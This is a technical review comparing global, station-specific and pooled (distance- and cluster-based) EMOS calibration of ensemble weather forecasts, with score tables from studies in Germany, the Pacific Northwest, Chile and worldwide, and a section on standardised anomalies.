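| Mean absolute error (°C or m/s) | 1.416 | 1.385 | 1.209 | 1.230 | 1.198 | 0.882 |
| Root-mean-square error (°C or m/s) | 1.817 | 1.782 | 1.560 | 1.836 | 1.822 | 1.239 |
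| Coverage, nominal 96.1% | 58.1% | 95.3% | 97.0% | 59.3% | 93.7% | 94.3% |
| Interval width (°C or m/s) | 3.02 | 7.30 | 6.82 | 2.43 | 5.62 | 4.49 |

The station-specific fit lowered the CRPS by 14% for temperature and 28% for wind speed compared with the global fit. The global fit lowered the CRPS of the raw ensemble by 12% to 13% but the mean absolute error by only 2% to 3%, so most of its benefit came from correcting the spread. The station-specific fit did better because it also corrected the centre of the forecast, lowering the mean absolute error by 15% for temperature and 28% for wind speed.

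This difference would not have been visible from coverage alone, because both fits came within about 2.5 percentage points of the nominal value for both variables. For temperature, the global fit was slightly closer to nominal because the station-specific intervals covered a few too many observations. Yet the station-specific intervals were 7% narrower for temperature and 20% narrower for wind speed.

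The root-mean-square errors give another estimate of the differences between stations. If the errors that only the station-specific fit removes are independent of the remaining errors, their mean squares add. For temperature, $1.782^2-1.560^2=0.74$, which corresponds to a typical station-specific error of 0.86 °C. This is close to the 0.81 °C from Rasp and Lerch's scores, although the two studies overlap in region, model and test year. The different training windows may also have contributed to the difference.

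For wind speed, the same calculation gives 1.34 m/s, more than the 1.24 m/s that remained after the station-specific fit. More than half of the global fit's mean squared error therefore came from differences that separate coefficients could remove. By the break-even rule for estimating a bias, $n>v^2/\tau^2$, a separate correction would reduce error after one independent day for wind speed and four for temperature. These numbers are higher in practice because successive days are correlated and there are additional coefficients to estimate, but a 60-day record is still well above them.

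### Why the advantage for wind speed varies so much

A coarse grid is one possible reason why the advantage for wind speed was so much larger in Germany than in the Pacific Northwest, but station-specific errors can also be large on a finer grid. They were large in the forecasts that Scheuerer and Möller calibrated at 286 German stations, which had a 2.8 km grid. At the Zugspitze, Germany's highest mountain, the ensemble underpredicted wind speed because the model did not fully resolve the terrain. At Mannheim and on the North Sea archipelago of Helgoland, its forecasts were generally quite accurate.

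Scheuerer and Möller first fitted a simple model with three coefficients per station, namely an intercept, a slope on the ensemble mean and a constant error variance. They then added weights for the 20 members and two coefficients for the variance, which all stations shared. With a truncated normal distribution and a 70-day window, the mean CRPS in 2012 was:

| Time of day | Raw ensemble (m/s) | Three coefficients per station (m/s) | With shared weights and variance coefficients (m/s) |
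|---|---|---|---|
| 06 UTC | 0.941 | 0.604 | 0.602 |
| 12 UTC | 0.960 | 0.684 | 0.680 |
| 18 UTC | 0.957 | 0.678 | 0.674 |

The three station-specific coefficients lowered the CRPS by 29% to 36%, and the shared ones lowered it by less than another 1%. Estimating member weights or the effect of the ensemble variance separately at each station would therefore have improved these forecasts little. Scheuerer and Möller did not test a completely global fit, so their scores do not show how much of the improvement required station-specific coefficients.

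On the much coarser 0.5° grid, a station-specific fit lowered the raw ensemble's CRPS by 37%, not much more than on the 2.8 km grid. In the Pacific Northwest, on a 12 km grid, the reduction was only 19%. Grid spacing alone therefore does not explain the regional difference. The choice of stations may matter more, since the Pacific Northwest observations came from an automated network mostly at airports, which tend to be open and level. The German network includes summits, islands and towns, where exposure to wind varies more.

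### Wind speed worldwide, up to 15 days ahead

Baran and Lakatos compared the fits at 8,726 stations around the world. They calibrated ECMWF wind speed forecasts for lead times of 1 to 15 days, using a truncated normal distribution and a 60-day training window. The test covered the 262 days ending on 31 May 2024. They also tested a semi-local fit, in which they sorted the stations into 90 groups with similar winds and forecast errors and estimated one set of coefficients for each group.

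The station-specific fit had the lowest mean CRPS for the first six days, and after that the semi-local fit did about as well. Overall, both improved on the raw ensemble more than the global fit did. The global fit improved the median forecast less than it improved the CRPS, as in the German test.

Each group in the semi-local fit contained 97 stations on average, so 60 days provided about 5,800 cases for each set of coefficients, compared with 60 in a station-specific fit. Baran and Lakatos also tried 30-day and 90-day windows, but their 11-month archive was too short for much longer ones. Hemri and colleagues had found that a full year worked best for station-specific wind forecasts, so the tie after day 6 may not hold for stations with longer records.

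Baran and Lakatos chose the number of groups and the length of the window by comparing scores over 232 of the 262 test days, so the choice of groups may also have favoured the semi-local fit slightly.

Station-specific calibration improved the average score but did not make forecasts of strong winds much better. Baran and Lakatos evaluated these forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability that the wind exceeds a given speed and the outcome (1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't). The CRPS is the integral of this score over all thresholds. Station-specific calibration clearly improved the Brier score for a threshold of 5 m/s, but the improvement was smaller at 10 m/s and smaller still at 15 m/s.

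Baran and Lakatos suggest using a distribution with a heavier tail for strong winds. A short record probably also contributes to the problem. If the wind at a station exceeds 15 m/s on 1% of days, and the days are independent, a 60-day window has a 55% chance of containing no such day. The coefficients then depend entirely on weaker winds. Pooling stations would supply more cases of strong wind, but from places where the relation between forecast and observation may differ.

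### Rain, solar irradiance and visibility

The evidence for other variables is less direct. *Parametric post-processing of dual-resolution precipitation forecasts* (2022) states that station-specific fits generally perform better than global ones but need rather long training periods. This is a general judgement about EMOS rather than a result from tests on rain.

Short station records are a particular problem for rainfall forecasts. If it rains on one day in three, a 40-day record contains about 13 wet days from which to estimate the distribution of rainfall amounts. A global fit for 100 stations would have about 1,300, although many would come from the same weather systems.

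A global fit can produce competitive rain forecasts. In *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics*, Scheuerer used the same coefficients for a whole forecast region. Even the basic version compared well with two established calibration methods, Bayesian model averaging and extended logistic regression, and adding forecasts from neighbouring grid points improved it further. However, Scheuerer called sharing coefficients "contentious" and did not compare the global fit with station-specific EMOS.

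For solar irradiance, *A Composite-Loss Graph Neural Network for the Multivariate Post-Processing of Ensemble Weather* (2025) uses semi-local EMOS as a benchmark, on the grounds that grouping stations makes the estimates more robust and preserves local differences better than a global fit. This is plausible, but the advantage was not measured. For cloud cover, ECMWF's calibration study used station-specific coefficients throughout, so it does not show how a global fit would have performed.

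Visibility requires a more complicated model, because most observations fall into two separate ranges and instruments have an upper limit. Baran and Baran (2023), in *Parametric model for post-processing visibility ensemble forecasts*, combine two distributions. Their model has 17 coefficients, which is a lot to estimate from one station's record. Their datasets contain only 13 and 32 stations, so a global fit also has far fewer cases per day than in the large wind studies.

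Baran and Baran warn that a global fit may not beat the raw ensemble if the region is large and the stations differ greatly. They cite Lerch and Baran as an example, but Lerch and Baran describe slight gains over the raw ensemble. The global fit also improved on the raw forecasts in Baran and Lakatos's worldwide test. At individual stations, however, a global fit can fail to beat the raw ensemble, as it did for the central forecasts at Sea-Tac.

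### Ensembles from AI weather models

Kocsis and Baran used station-specific EMOS to calibrate both the physics-based and the AI ensemble from ECMWF. They did not test a global fit, which they consider unsuitable for a varied, worldwide domain. Their results show that station-specific calibration works for AI forecasts, but not how much better it is than a global fit.

The AI ensemble had a grid spacing of about 30 km, compared with 9 km for the physics-based one. A coarser grid should leave more local error for station-specific coefficients to correct. Calibration removed most of the AI ensemble's disadvantage, which is consistent with this. But a global fit could also have removed part of that disadvantage, especially if the two ensembles differed in average bias or spread.

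Kocsis and Baran also compared EMOS with quantile regression, which estimates each quantile of the forecast distribution without assuming a particular shape. Quantile regression has many more coefficients, so they fitted it to 100 groups of similar stations. EMOS had the lower mean CRPS up to day 7, but the difference was significant only on days 1 to 3 for the physics-based ensemble and days 1 to 4 for the AI ensemble. Kocsis and Baran suggest that EMOS did better because it has few enough coefficients to be fitted separately for each station.

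However, quantile regression had better coverage at all lead times. It was also significantly better for the 5th percentile throughout and for the 95th percentile after day 7, so the fit with the better CRPS can still be worse in the tails. The two fits differed in both regression method and training data, so the comparison cannot show which caused these differences.

The training window also mattered for AI forecasts. Kocsis and Baran chose 60 days because 30-day windows gave unstable models at lead times beyond 10 days. ECMWF upgraded both ensembles in May 2026, so the 2025 scores are for earlier versions.

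### Where the global fit ties or wins

The global fit has its clearest advantage at stations without a record. Lakatos excluded 30 temperature stations and 53 wind stations from training, then tested the fits on them. The station-specific method had to use coefficients from the most similar training station. The global fit had the better CRPS for both variables, the reverse of the result at stations with records.

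A global fit can also win because the alternative does not work, as happened with Lerch and Baran's 15-coefficient wind model.

Global and station-specific fits often score about the same on measures of average calibration. They had the same reliability index in the Pacific Northwest and similar coverage in Germany. A forecaster who checks only the pooled histogram or coverage could conclude that separate coefficients bring no benefit, even when they reduce the CRPS by more than a quarter.

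### Results by variable, terrain, lead time and record length

The following table lists the scored comparisons by how much the station-specific fit improved on the global one. The measure is the energy score for wind vectors and the CRPS for the other variables.

| Variable and region | Source | Stations | Grid | Training, global / station-specific | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed, Germany | Lakatos | 129 | 0.5° | 35 / 60 days | 28% |
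| Temperature, Germany | Lakatos | 69 | 0.5° | 30 / 450 days | 14% |
| Temperature, Germany | Rasp and Lerch | 537 | 0.5° | 1 year for both | 11% |
| Wind vectors, Pacific Northwest | Schuhen and colleagues | 79 | 12 km | 30 / 40 days | 7% |
| Wind speed, Pacific Northwest | Schuhen and colleagues | 79 | 12 km | 30 / 40 days | 3% |

Wind speed results are at both ends of the table, so the size of the advantage does not depend on the weather variable alone. Both temperature results come from Germany and use forecasts interpolated without a height correction. There are no comparable figures here for rain, solar irradiance, cloud or visibility.

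The effect of terrain is hard to measure because these scores are averages over whole networks. The Zugspitze forecasts show how large a local error can be in the mountains. Rasp and Lerch also found that models fitted station by station tended to do better than neural networks at coastal and offshore sites, particularly with only one year of training data. They attribute this to errors specific to those places. A station can also need its own coefficients because the raw forecast is better there than elsewhere, as at Sea-Tac, a lowland airport.

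The advantage of separate fits shrinks with lead time because forecast errors grow while differences between stations may stay about the same. Suppose the biases have a standard deviation of 0.8 °C across stations. If the other errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, as they might two days ahead, ignoring the differences makes the expected CRPS 13% worse than the ideal. If the other errors grow to 4 °C, the figure is only 2%.

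The cost of estimating separate coefficients does not fall in the same way. With 60 independent days, estimating an intercept and a slope for each station makes the expected CRPS 1.7% worse than the ideal, whatever the size of the errors. If correlation reduces the information to that of 20 independent days, the loss is 5%, and the global fit would be better at the longer lead time. With a year of similarly correlated data, the loss falls to 0.8% and the station-specific fit is ahead again. (This assumes that stations do not share errors, which would make the global estimate less precise as well.)

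The amount of training data a station needs depends on the lead time and the number of coefficients. For two-day wind forecasts in the Pacific Northwest, 40 days were enough for a model with few coefficients. For temperature in Germany, extending the record from one year to nine did not change the CRPS of the station-specific fit. At lead times beyond 10 days, even a model with four coefficients was unstable with 30 days of data.

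## Pooling data from similar stations

A station's own record is often too short for a stable fit, while a global fit adds data from places where the errors are different. A semi-local fit adds data only from similar stations. Lerch and Baran proposed two ways of doing this and tested them on wind speed forecasts from GLAMEPS, a 52-member ensemble that two European modelling consortia ran over Europe and North Africa.

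Both methods choose a set of stations $A_s$ for each station $s$ and minimise the mean score over all training cases from that set:

$$\hat\theta_s=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{\sum_{r\in A_s}n_r}\;\sum_{r\in A_s}\sum_t C_{rt}(\theta).$$

If $A_s$ contains only the station itself, this is the station-specific fit. If it contains every station, it is the global fit.

### Adding the most similar stations

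The distance method pools data from station $s$ and the $L-1$ stations most similar to it. With $L=1$ the fit is station-specific, and with $L=1{,}738$, the number of stations in the GLAMEPS data, it is global.

"Distance" need not mean kilometres. Lerch and Baran tried five definitions:

- **Location** is the straight-line distance between two stations on the model's map.
- **Climate** compares the distributions of observed wind speed. With $\hat F_i(x)$ as the share of observations at station $i$ that are no higher than $x$, the distance is the average of $|\hat F_i(x)-\hat F_j(x)|$ over the 31 speeds 0, 0.5, 1, …, 15 m/s.
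- **Errors** does the same for the errors of the ensemble mean, at 41 values from −10 to 10 m/s.
- **Climate and errors** is the sum of those two distances.
- **Ensemble** compares the forecasts alone. For each day it takes $\sqrt{(\bar x_i-\bar x_j)^2+(S_i-S_j)^2}$, where $S$ is the ensemble standard deviation, and adds up the days.

Suppose the errors at two stations have distributions of the same shape, but the biases differ by 1 m/s. The area between the two distribution functions is then 1 m/s. At steps of 0.5 m/s, the 41 differences between the functions add up to about 2, so their mean, the error distance, is 2/41, or 0.049. A difference of 1 m/s in typical wind speed gives a climate distance of 2/31, or 0.065. The combined distance therefore gives a difference in typical wind speed about a third more weight than an equal difference in bias.

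When similarity is based on climate and forecast errors, the 100 stations most similar to Ouessant, an island off the western tip of Brittany, lie mostly on coasts and islands in northern Europe. If similarity is based on location instead, they include many inland stations. For Vienna, the most similar stations by climate and forecast errors are spread over the continent, mostly in France, Germany and Poland.

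Choosing or weighting training data in this way predates Lerch and Baran's work. *Area-covering postprocessing of ensemble precipitation forecasts using topographical and seasonal conditions* (2019) traces individually weighted training data to Hamill, Hagedorn and Whitaker's 2008 study of rain forecasts, which compared grid points by climate. Lerch and Baran added the comparison of forecast errors, which turned out to matter most.

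### Grouping stations with k-means

The cluster method sorts the stations into $k$ groups and makes one fit per group. On each forecast day it works as follows:

1. Describe each station by 24 numbers from the training window: 12 evenly spaced quantiles of its observed wind speeds and 12 of its forecast errors.
2. Pick $k$ starting centres, which are points in the same 24-dimensional space.
3. Assign each station to the nearest centre, then move each centre to the average of its stations. Repeat until no station changes group. This algorithm is called k-means.
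4. Pool the training cases within each group and estimate one set of coefficients for all its stations.

Setting $k=1$ puts all stations in one group and gives the global fit, while $k=1{,}738$ puts each station in its own group and gives the station-specific fit.

In the distance method, every station has its own set of partners, and these sets overlap. The method therefore needs 1,738 fits a day, each on $L$ times as much data as a station-specific fit. The cluster method needs only $k$ fits. Finding similar stations also takes less computation with clusters, because the distance method has to compare about 1.5 million pairs of stations. Lerch and Baran therefore calculated the distances once, from data for October 2013 to February 2014, but formed new clusters every day. Daily clustering improved the CRPS by 1% to 5% compared with fixed clusters.

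The groups depend partly on the random starting centres. Lakatos ran the procedure ten times and averaged the scores. A station near the edge of a group can also switch groups from one day to the next, and its coefficients then change abruptly even if its own errors have hardly changed.

Several later studies group stations into clusters when a model has too many coefficients to estimate from one station's record. *Parametric post-processing of dual-resolution precipitation forecasts* does this for rain. Kocsis and Baran tried between 20 and 500 clusters for their quantile regression and chose 100.

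### Results for GLAMEPS wind speed

The test covered 18-hour forecasts for 1 March to 18 May 2014, with an 80-day training window. All fits in the table use the truncated normal model with four coefficients. The nominal coverage is 96.2%.

| Fit | Stations per fit | Mean CRPS (m/s) | Error of the median (m/s) | Coverage | Interval width (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | – | 1.058 | 1.376 | 67.1% | 3.50 |
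| Global | 1,738 | 0.957 | 1.324 | 90.3% | 6.36 |
| Station-specific | 1 | 0.790 | 1.100 | 88.7% | 5.12 |
| Distance: ensemble | 3 | 0.874 | 1.220 | 90.2% | 5.95 |
| Distance: location | 3 | 0.873 | 1.218 | 90.2% | 5.99 |
| Distance: climate | 5 | 0.816 | 1.136 | 90.0% | 5.61 |
| Distance: errors | 5 | 0.774 | 1.083 | 90.3% | 5.25 |
| Distance: climate and errors | 3 | 0.766 | 1.069 | 89.9% | 5.16 |
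| Clusters: climate | 25 on average | 0.836 | 1.162 | 89.8% | 5.68 |
| Clusters: errors | 25 on average | 0.789 | 1.103 | 89.9% | 5.25 |
| Clusters: climate and errors | 25 on average | 0.782 | 1.091 | 89.7% | 5.19 |

The station-specific score is an estimate, because Lerch and Baran replaced unusable coefficients with earlier ones in about 0.1% of the cases. These cases can hardly account for the 0.024 m/s difference between this fit and the best semi-local one, since their scores would have to be 24 m/s worse than the rest. Coefficients that were poorly estimated but still usable may have worsened the score more.

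The best semi-local fit scored 20% better than the global fit but only 3% better than the station-specific one. Most of the improvement over the global fit therefore came from not sharing coefficients between dissimilar stations, which a station-specific fit also achieves. Pooling raised coverage from 88.7% to 89.9% with almost the same interval width, as expected if 80 days are too few to estimate the forecast variance well. But every fit was at least 5.9 percentage points below the nominal coverage, so a lack of data was not the main reason the intervals were too narrow.

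### Why similar errors helped more than nearness

Adding data from the two nearest stations made the CRPS 11% worse than using the station's own data alone. Adding data from two stations with a similar climate and similar errors made it 3% better.

EMOS corrects forecast errors, so its coefficients carry over from one station to another only if the two stations have similar errors. A harbour and a hilltop 10 km apart have the same weather and often the same grid point, but the model may overestimate the wind at one and underestimate it at the other. Two exposed headlands hundreds of kilometres apart, however, may have nearly the same bias. A distant station also adds more new information than a nearby one, because neighbouring stations tend to have large errors on the same days.

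Pooling stations with similar climates helps for a related reason. A station with much lighter winds than the model's grid box is probably sheltered, so its observations are some evidence of the forecast's bias there, even without a comparison with the forecast. The ensemble distance lacks this information. Nearby stations have similar forecasts, so this distance selected mostly the same partners as location did and scored the same.

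The German data in Lakatos support the same conclusion. The clusters there were based only on the ensemble's mean and standard deviation, without any observations or errors. At stations with records, they lowered the CRPS by only 2% for temperature and 4% for wind speed compared with a global fit, far less than station-specific coefficients did. Observations were left out so that a place without any could still join a group. *Clustering-based spatial interpolation of parametric post-processing models* (2024) develops this extension.

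### Fitting the 15-coefficient model

GLAMEPS combines four model versions, each with three kinds of member: an unperturbed run, six perturbed members and six more that started six hours earlier. Giving each of the twelve kinds its own weight produces the model with 15 coefficients that could not be fitted station by station.

An 80-day record provides about five cases per coefficient. Members from the same model version that started six hours apart usually give similar forecasts, so the predictors are also likely to be nearly redundant, like some of the members at Hope Airport. If two predictors have a correlation of 0.95, the variance of their estimated weights is about 10 times as large as if they were uncorrelated ($1/(1-0.95^2)$), and the numerical search has no clear minimum.

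Pooling solved this problem. With ten stations per fit, the same window provides 800 cases, and with 70 clusters it provides about 2,000 on average. The search then worked, but the extra coefficients hardly improved the forecasts. The full model scored slightly worse than a version with 11 coefficients, which ignores the difference in starting times. With clusters, that version scored 0.781 m/s and the four-coefficient model 0.782 m/s. With the best distance, the 11-coefficient version scored 0.770 m/s and the four-coefficient model 0.766 m/s. For these forecasts, dropping the separate weights would have solved the problem as well as pooling did.

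### How many stations to pool

Suppose that a pool has $L$ stations whose true biases vary with standard deviation $\tau_L$, and that errors have standard deviation $v$ and are independent between days and stations. If the pool's average error over $n$ days serves as the bias estimate for each member, the mean squared error of that estimate is

$$\tau_L^2\Big(1-\frac1L\Big)+\frac{v^2}{nL}.$$

A station's own average has a mean squared error of $v^2/n$. Subtracting one from the other shows that pooling is better when

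$$\tau_L^2<\frac{v^2}{n},$$

whatever the size of the pool. This is the break-even rule for a global fit, with the variation inside the pool in place of the variation across the network. More stations reduce the sampling error, but each further station is less similar than the last, so $\tau_L$ grows with $L$ and at some point the pool becomes too mixed.

As a rough guide, the GLAMEPS station-specific CRPS of 0.790 m/s corresponds to $v=1.40$ m/s, and the global score of 0.957 m/s then implies that biases vary by about 0.96 m/s across the network. With 80 independent days, the break-even value is $1.40/\sqrt{80}=0.16$ m/s, so biases within a useful pool can vary only about one-sixth as much as they do across the whole network.

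By the same reasoning, estimating an intercept and a slope from 80 independent days raises the expected CRPS by 1.2%. If correlation between days reduces the information to that of 27 independent days, the increase is 3.7%. The 3% improvement is therefore close to the most that better estimates of these two coefficients could provide.

Lerch and Baran tested different pool sizes. When they measured the distance between stations by location, the four-coefficient model generally got worse with every station added. When they measured it by forecast errors, the larger models worked best with 10 to 30 stations, since they had more coefficients to estimate. When they grouped stations into clusters, the score improved up to about 100 clusters, though often only slightly beyond 40 to 70, and got worse with many more. The number of quantiles made little difference once there were 5 to 10, and the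 length of the training window mattered much less than the choice of distance.

The cluster method groups stations by their errors in the same window that it then uses for the fit. If chance has made a station's average error 0.2 m/s too high in that window, its group will tend to contain stations with equally high averages. The pooled estimate then keeps much of the chance error instead of averaging it out, although the other coefficients still benefit from the additional cases. The distance method mostly avoids this problem because it used earlier data to select the stations. This may be one reason why it scored slightly better than the cluster method, but its pools were also smaller and centred on the station in question.

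Neither method gives a station's own record more weight than a partner's. A forecaster could give it more weight by shrinking the station's estimate towards the average of its group instead of the average of the whole network. For $v=1.4$ m/s, 80 independent days and biases with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s within the group, the station's own estimate would get a weight of 0.79. The mean squared error would be 0.019 m²/s², compared with 0.025 for the station's own estimate alone and 0.09 for the average of a large group.

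### Groups by altitude and by k-means in Chile

K-means can fail on a small network with one very unusual station. In *Statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts of temperature in Santiago de Chile*, Díaz, Nicolis and colleagues (2018) calibrated one-day forecasts for 19 stations at elevations between 145 and 2,750 m. The ensemble had nine members with different model physics on a 2 km grid. Each member had its own weight, so the regression had 12 coefficients, and the training window was only 20 days.

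With two clusters, the algorithm put El Colorado, the station at 2,750 m, alone in a group almost 28% of the time. For forecasts valid at 18 UTC, it did so on 76 of 102 days. The station's fit then had 20 cases for 12 coefficients, which caused the numerical problems that pooling should prevent. A minimum group size would be a simple way to avoid this.

Díaz and colleagues used fixed altitude groups instead, with four stations below 400 m, eleven between 400 and 750 m, and four above 750 m. The four highest stations were also the only ones where the raw forecasts were systematically too cold, so grouping by altitude put stations with similar errors together.

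| Forecast | Mean CRPS (°C) | Error of the median (°C) | Coverage (nominal 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.769 | 2.321 | 60.6% |
| Global fit | 1.306 | 1.850 | 76.6% |
| Altitude groups | 1.225 | 1.725 | 75.2% |

Grouping the stations lowered the CRPS by 6% relative to the global fit. The improvement was largest in the forecasts for 15 and 18 UTC, at 10% and 11%, and practically zero at 09 UTC. The overall difference was not significant in a test that allows for correlation between days. The sample contains more than 14,000 forecasts, but they come from only 102 days in one small region. The lower coverage also suggests that 80 cases, the most that four stations can supply in 20 days, are few for estimating 12 coefficients.

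Clustering gave a larger gain for wind. Díaz, Nicolis and colleagues (2021), in *Post-processing methods for calibrating the wind speed forecasts*, used the same kind of ensemble for 37 stations around Valparaíso and Santiago, from sea level to about 3,000 m. With a 65-day window and three k-means clusters, the CRPS was 0.511 m/s, 16% lower than the global fit's 0.608 m/s. The raw ensemble's CRPS was 1.172 m/s. Clustering also brought coverage from 82.1% to 80.3%, very close to the nominal 80%.

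Díaz and colleagues repeated the comparison with quantile regression forests, which build many decision trees to sort past cases by their predictors and take the forecast quantiles from the past cases most like the current one. With only the nine wind forecasts as predictors, clustering reduced the forest's CRPS by 15%, from 0.579 to 0.494 m/s. When they added other weather variables and facts about each site, such as its altitude and the weather model's terrain height, the CRPS without clustering was 0.444 m/s, and clustering reduced it by only 3%. Altitude and terrain height were the most important predictors. Much of the benefit of clustering thus came from information about the sites, which can also be given directly to a single model.

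Neither Chilean study tested a station-specific fit, so they show only that grouping can improve on a global one.

### Short windows and long lead times

A direct test of how the record length affects the choice comes from Baran, Leutbecher and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical post-processing of dual-resolution ensemble forecasts*. They calibrated ECMWF temperature forecasts for about 4,500 stations worldwide in July and August 2016. The semi-local fit used 200 clusters with 22 or 23 stations each on average. The following CRPS values are for the 50-member ensemble on an 18 km grid:

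| Lead time | Raw ensemble (°C) | Window | Station-specific (°C) | Clusters (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.258 | 10 days | 0.925 | 0.894 |
| | | 30 days | 0.851 | 0.869 |
| 5 days | 1.391 | 10 days | 1.205 | 1.142 |
| | | 30 days | 1.099 | 1.102 |

With 10 days of data, the cluster fit was 3% better than the station-specific fit at a lead time of one day and 5% better at five days. With 30 days, the station-specific fit was 2% better at one day and about as good at five. Cutting the window from 30 to 10 days worsened the station-specific score by 9% to 10% and the cluster score by only 3% to 4%. The clusters lost some accuracy even though each still had about 225 cases, presumably because ten days contain few distinct weather patterns.

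Clusters have an advantage in the tails that the CRPS does not show. The quantile score measures the accuracy of a single quantile and, like the CRPS, is better when lower. For the 2nd percentile, with a 30-day window, clusters scored 0.093 against 0.097 for the station-specific fit one day ahead, and 0.110 against 0.118 five days ahead. Extreme quantiles depend strongly on the forecast variance, which a fit to a short record tends to underestimate.

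Before fitting, Baran and colleagues adjusted all forecasts by 6.5 °C per kilometre of height difference between model and station. A station-specific fit does not need this adjustment, because its intercept can correct a constant error caused by height. The cluster fit did better with the adjustment, which removes a known difference between stations that share coefficients. It should help any pooled fit for the same reason.

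Longer lead times also favour pooling, because the errors grow. In *Statistical post-processing of heat index ensemble forecasts* (2020), which covers heat stress measures that combine temperature and humidity, cluster-based fits outperformed station-specific ones after day 4 when the training period was limited. In the worldwide wind test by Baran and Lakatos, the two performed equally well after day 6.

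### Settings chosen on the test days

A semi-local fit has settings that the other fits lack, such as the distance, $L$ and $k$. If researchers choose these by their scores on the test days, the reported score is partly luck. Lerch and Baran compared settings by mean CRPS over the same evaluation period for which they reported results. Their archive had only 161 days, so 80-day windows left no other days to use.

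By a rough calculation, the best of 100 equally good settings will look about 2.5 standard errors better than their average if their chance errors are independent. For luck alone to explain the best setting's lead of 0.024 m/s over the station-specific fit, the standard error would have to be about 0.01 m/s. Over 79 independent days, the difference in score between two fits, averaged over 1,738 stations, would have to vary from day to day by 0.085 m/s, or 11% of the mean score. That is a lot for fits that start from the same forecasts and share much of their training data. A wide range of other settings also beat the station-specific fit.

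Luck could still account for part of the lead, and for small differences such as 0.766 against 0.774 m/s. It cannot explain the lead of 0.19 m/s over the global fit, or why grouping stations by similar errors worked so much better than grouping them by distance. The 80-day limit on training data is a more serious concern in the comparison with station-specific coefficients, because Hemri and colleagues found that a full year worked best for wind speed.

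Baran and Lakatos chose the number of clusters by the scores on 232 of their 262 test days, which can only help the semi-local fit. The station-specific fit still scored better at lead times up to six days, so this choice cannot explain its lead there and may have made it look smaller. The tie at longer lead times is less certain, because the tuning could have hidden a slight lead for the station-specific fit.

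For temperature in Chile, Díaz and colleagues compared training windows on 62 of the 102 test days, and they drew the altitude boundaries after examining the errors at each station. For wind, they used the global fit to compare windows on 124 of the 179 test days. Any advantage from choosing the window this way would have gone to the global fit, so it does not explain why clustering did better.

This criticism applies least to the temperature study by Baran and colleagues. They chose 200 clusters to match the average group size in the GLAMEPS study, and used a 30-day window because the archive was short. Clusters outperformed the alternatives with ten days of data, and did about the same or worse with thirty. This finding does not depend on tuning, although it covers only one northern summer.

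Forecasters with a longer archive can choose the settings on one part and test them on a later part. Baran and Lakatos, with eleven months of data, could have chosen the number of clusters using autumn data and tested it on data from January onward. To use every day of data, forecasters can instead choose the settings anew for each forecast, based only on the scores of past forecasts.

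## Giving one shared model information about each station

In the Chilean wind study, clustering hardly helped once the model included each site's altitude and terrain height as predictors. A single fit to all stations can therefore correct each station's forecasts differently if the inputs describe the station. The main ways to do this are to express forecasts and observations relative to the local climate, add station characteristics to the regression, or train a neural network that learns a few numbers for each station.

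### Standardised anomalies

A temperature of 20 °C in early May is ordinary in an Alpine valley and extraordinary at 1,900 m. Dabernig, Mayr and colleagues (2016), in *Spatial Ensemble Post-Processing with Standardized Anomalies*, therefore measure how unusual a value is for its place and season. They subtract the climatological mean and divide by the climatological standard deviation, for observations and forecasts alike:

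$$\tilde y=\frac{y-\mu_y}{\sigma_y},\qquad \tilde x=\frac{\bar x-\mu_x}{\sigma_x},\qquad \tilde s=\frac{\log S-\mu_{\log S}}{\sigma_{\log S}}.$$

Each $\mu$ and $\sigma$ is a smooth curve over the year. One regression then covers all stations and seasons:

$$\tilde y\sim N\big(b_0+b_1\tilde x,\;[\exp(c_0+c_1\tilde s)]^2\big).$$

Converting back to degrees gives the forecast for a station:

$$\mu=\mu_y+\sigma_y\,(b_0+b_1\tilde x),\qquad \sigma=\sigma_y\exp(c_0+c_1\tilde s).$$

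Suppose $b_0=0$, $b_1=0.9$, and the spread term $\exp(c_0+c_1\tilde s)$ is 0.4 today at both stations below. The climate values are invented.

| | Valley | Mountain |
|---|---|---|
| Observed mean and standard deviation (°C) | 20 and 4 | 10 and 3 |
| Forecast mean and standard deviation (°C) | 14 and 3 | 10 and 3 |
| Today's ensemble mean (°C) | 17 | 13 |
| Standardised anomaly $\tilde x$ | +1 | +1 |
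| Corrected centre (°C) | 23.6 | 12.7 |
| Corrected standard deviation (°C) | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The same coefficients raise the valley forecast by 6.6 °C and lower the mountain forecast by 0.3 °C. In ordinary units, the valley has an intercept of 3.2 °C and a slope of 1.2, and the mountain has an intercept of 1.0 °C and a slope of 0.9. A valley correction of this size is realistic. Dabernig and colleagues show a site at 254 m where the ECMWF terrain is at 1,380 m. At 5.5 °C per kilometre, that height difference makes the forecast about 6 °C too cold.

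The method still assumes that forecasts are equally informative everywhere. In a least-squares fit, the slope between standardised variables is their correlation $r$, and the remaining error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. If $r$ is 0.9 at half the stations and 0.8 at the rest, a shared fit gives forecasts about 20% too wide at the first half and 12% too narrow at the second. Width errors of this size raise the expected CRPS by less than 1%.

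Dabernig and colleagues tested the method on 18-hour temperature forecasts for 40 stations in South Tyrol, at elevations from 208 to 1,900 m, with data from 2010 to 2015. They used station-specific EMOS with a 30-day window as the reference. Standardised anomalies, fitted separately for each station on the full record, scored about 4% better on average. Replacing the separate fits with one shared fit made no significant difference. With a climatology from only the last 30 days, the shared fit performed about as well as the reference. The improvement therefore came from the longer record, which the seasonal curves made usable, and not from pooling stations.

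Also dividing by the standard deviation improved the scores by about 4% compared with subtracting the mean alone, provided that the climatology covered the full record. Adding each station's typical error size as another predictor of the spread did not improve the scores further.

The shared regression has only four coefficients, but the climate curves have many more and provide most of the correction for each station. If a station has a short record, its climatology is uncertain, and so is its correction. Observations often go back further than forecasts, which helps to estimate $\mu_y$ and $\sigma_y$. But if the observed and forecast climatologies cover different years, any difference in climate between those years looks like model bias.

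### Station predictors and station effects

Much of the bias at a station can have a known cause. For temperature, the regression can include the station's height above the model terrain, $h_s$:

$$\mu=a+b\,\bar x+e\,h_s+u_s.$$

With $h_s$ in kilometres, ECMWF's fixed height adjustment corresponds to $e=-5.5$, but the regression can estimate $e$ from the data. This adds only one coefficient, which all stations share. The station effect $u_s$ is the station's remaining bias.

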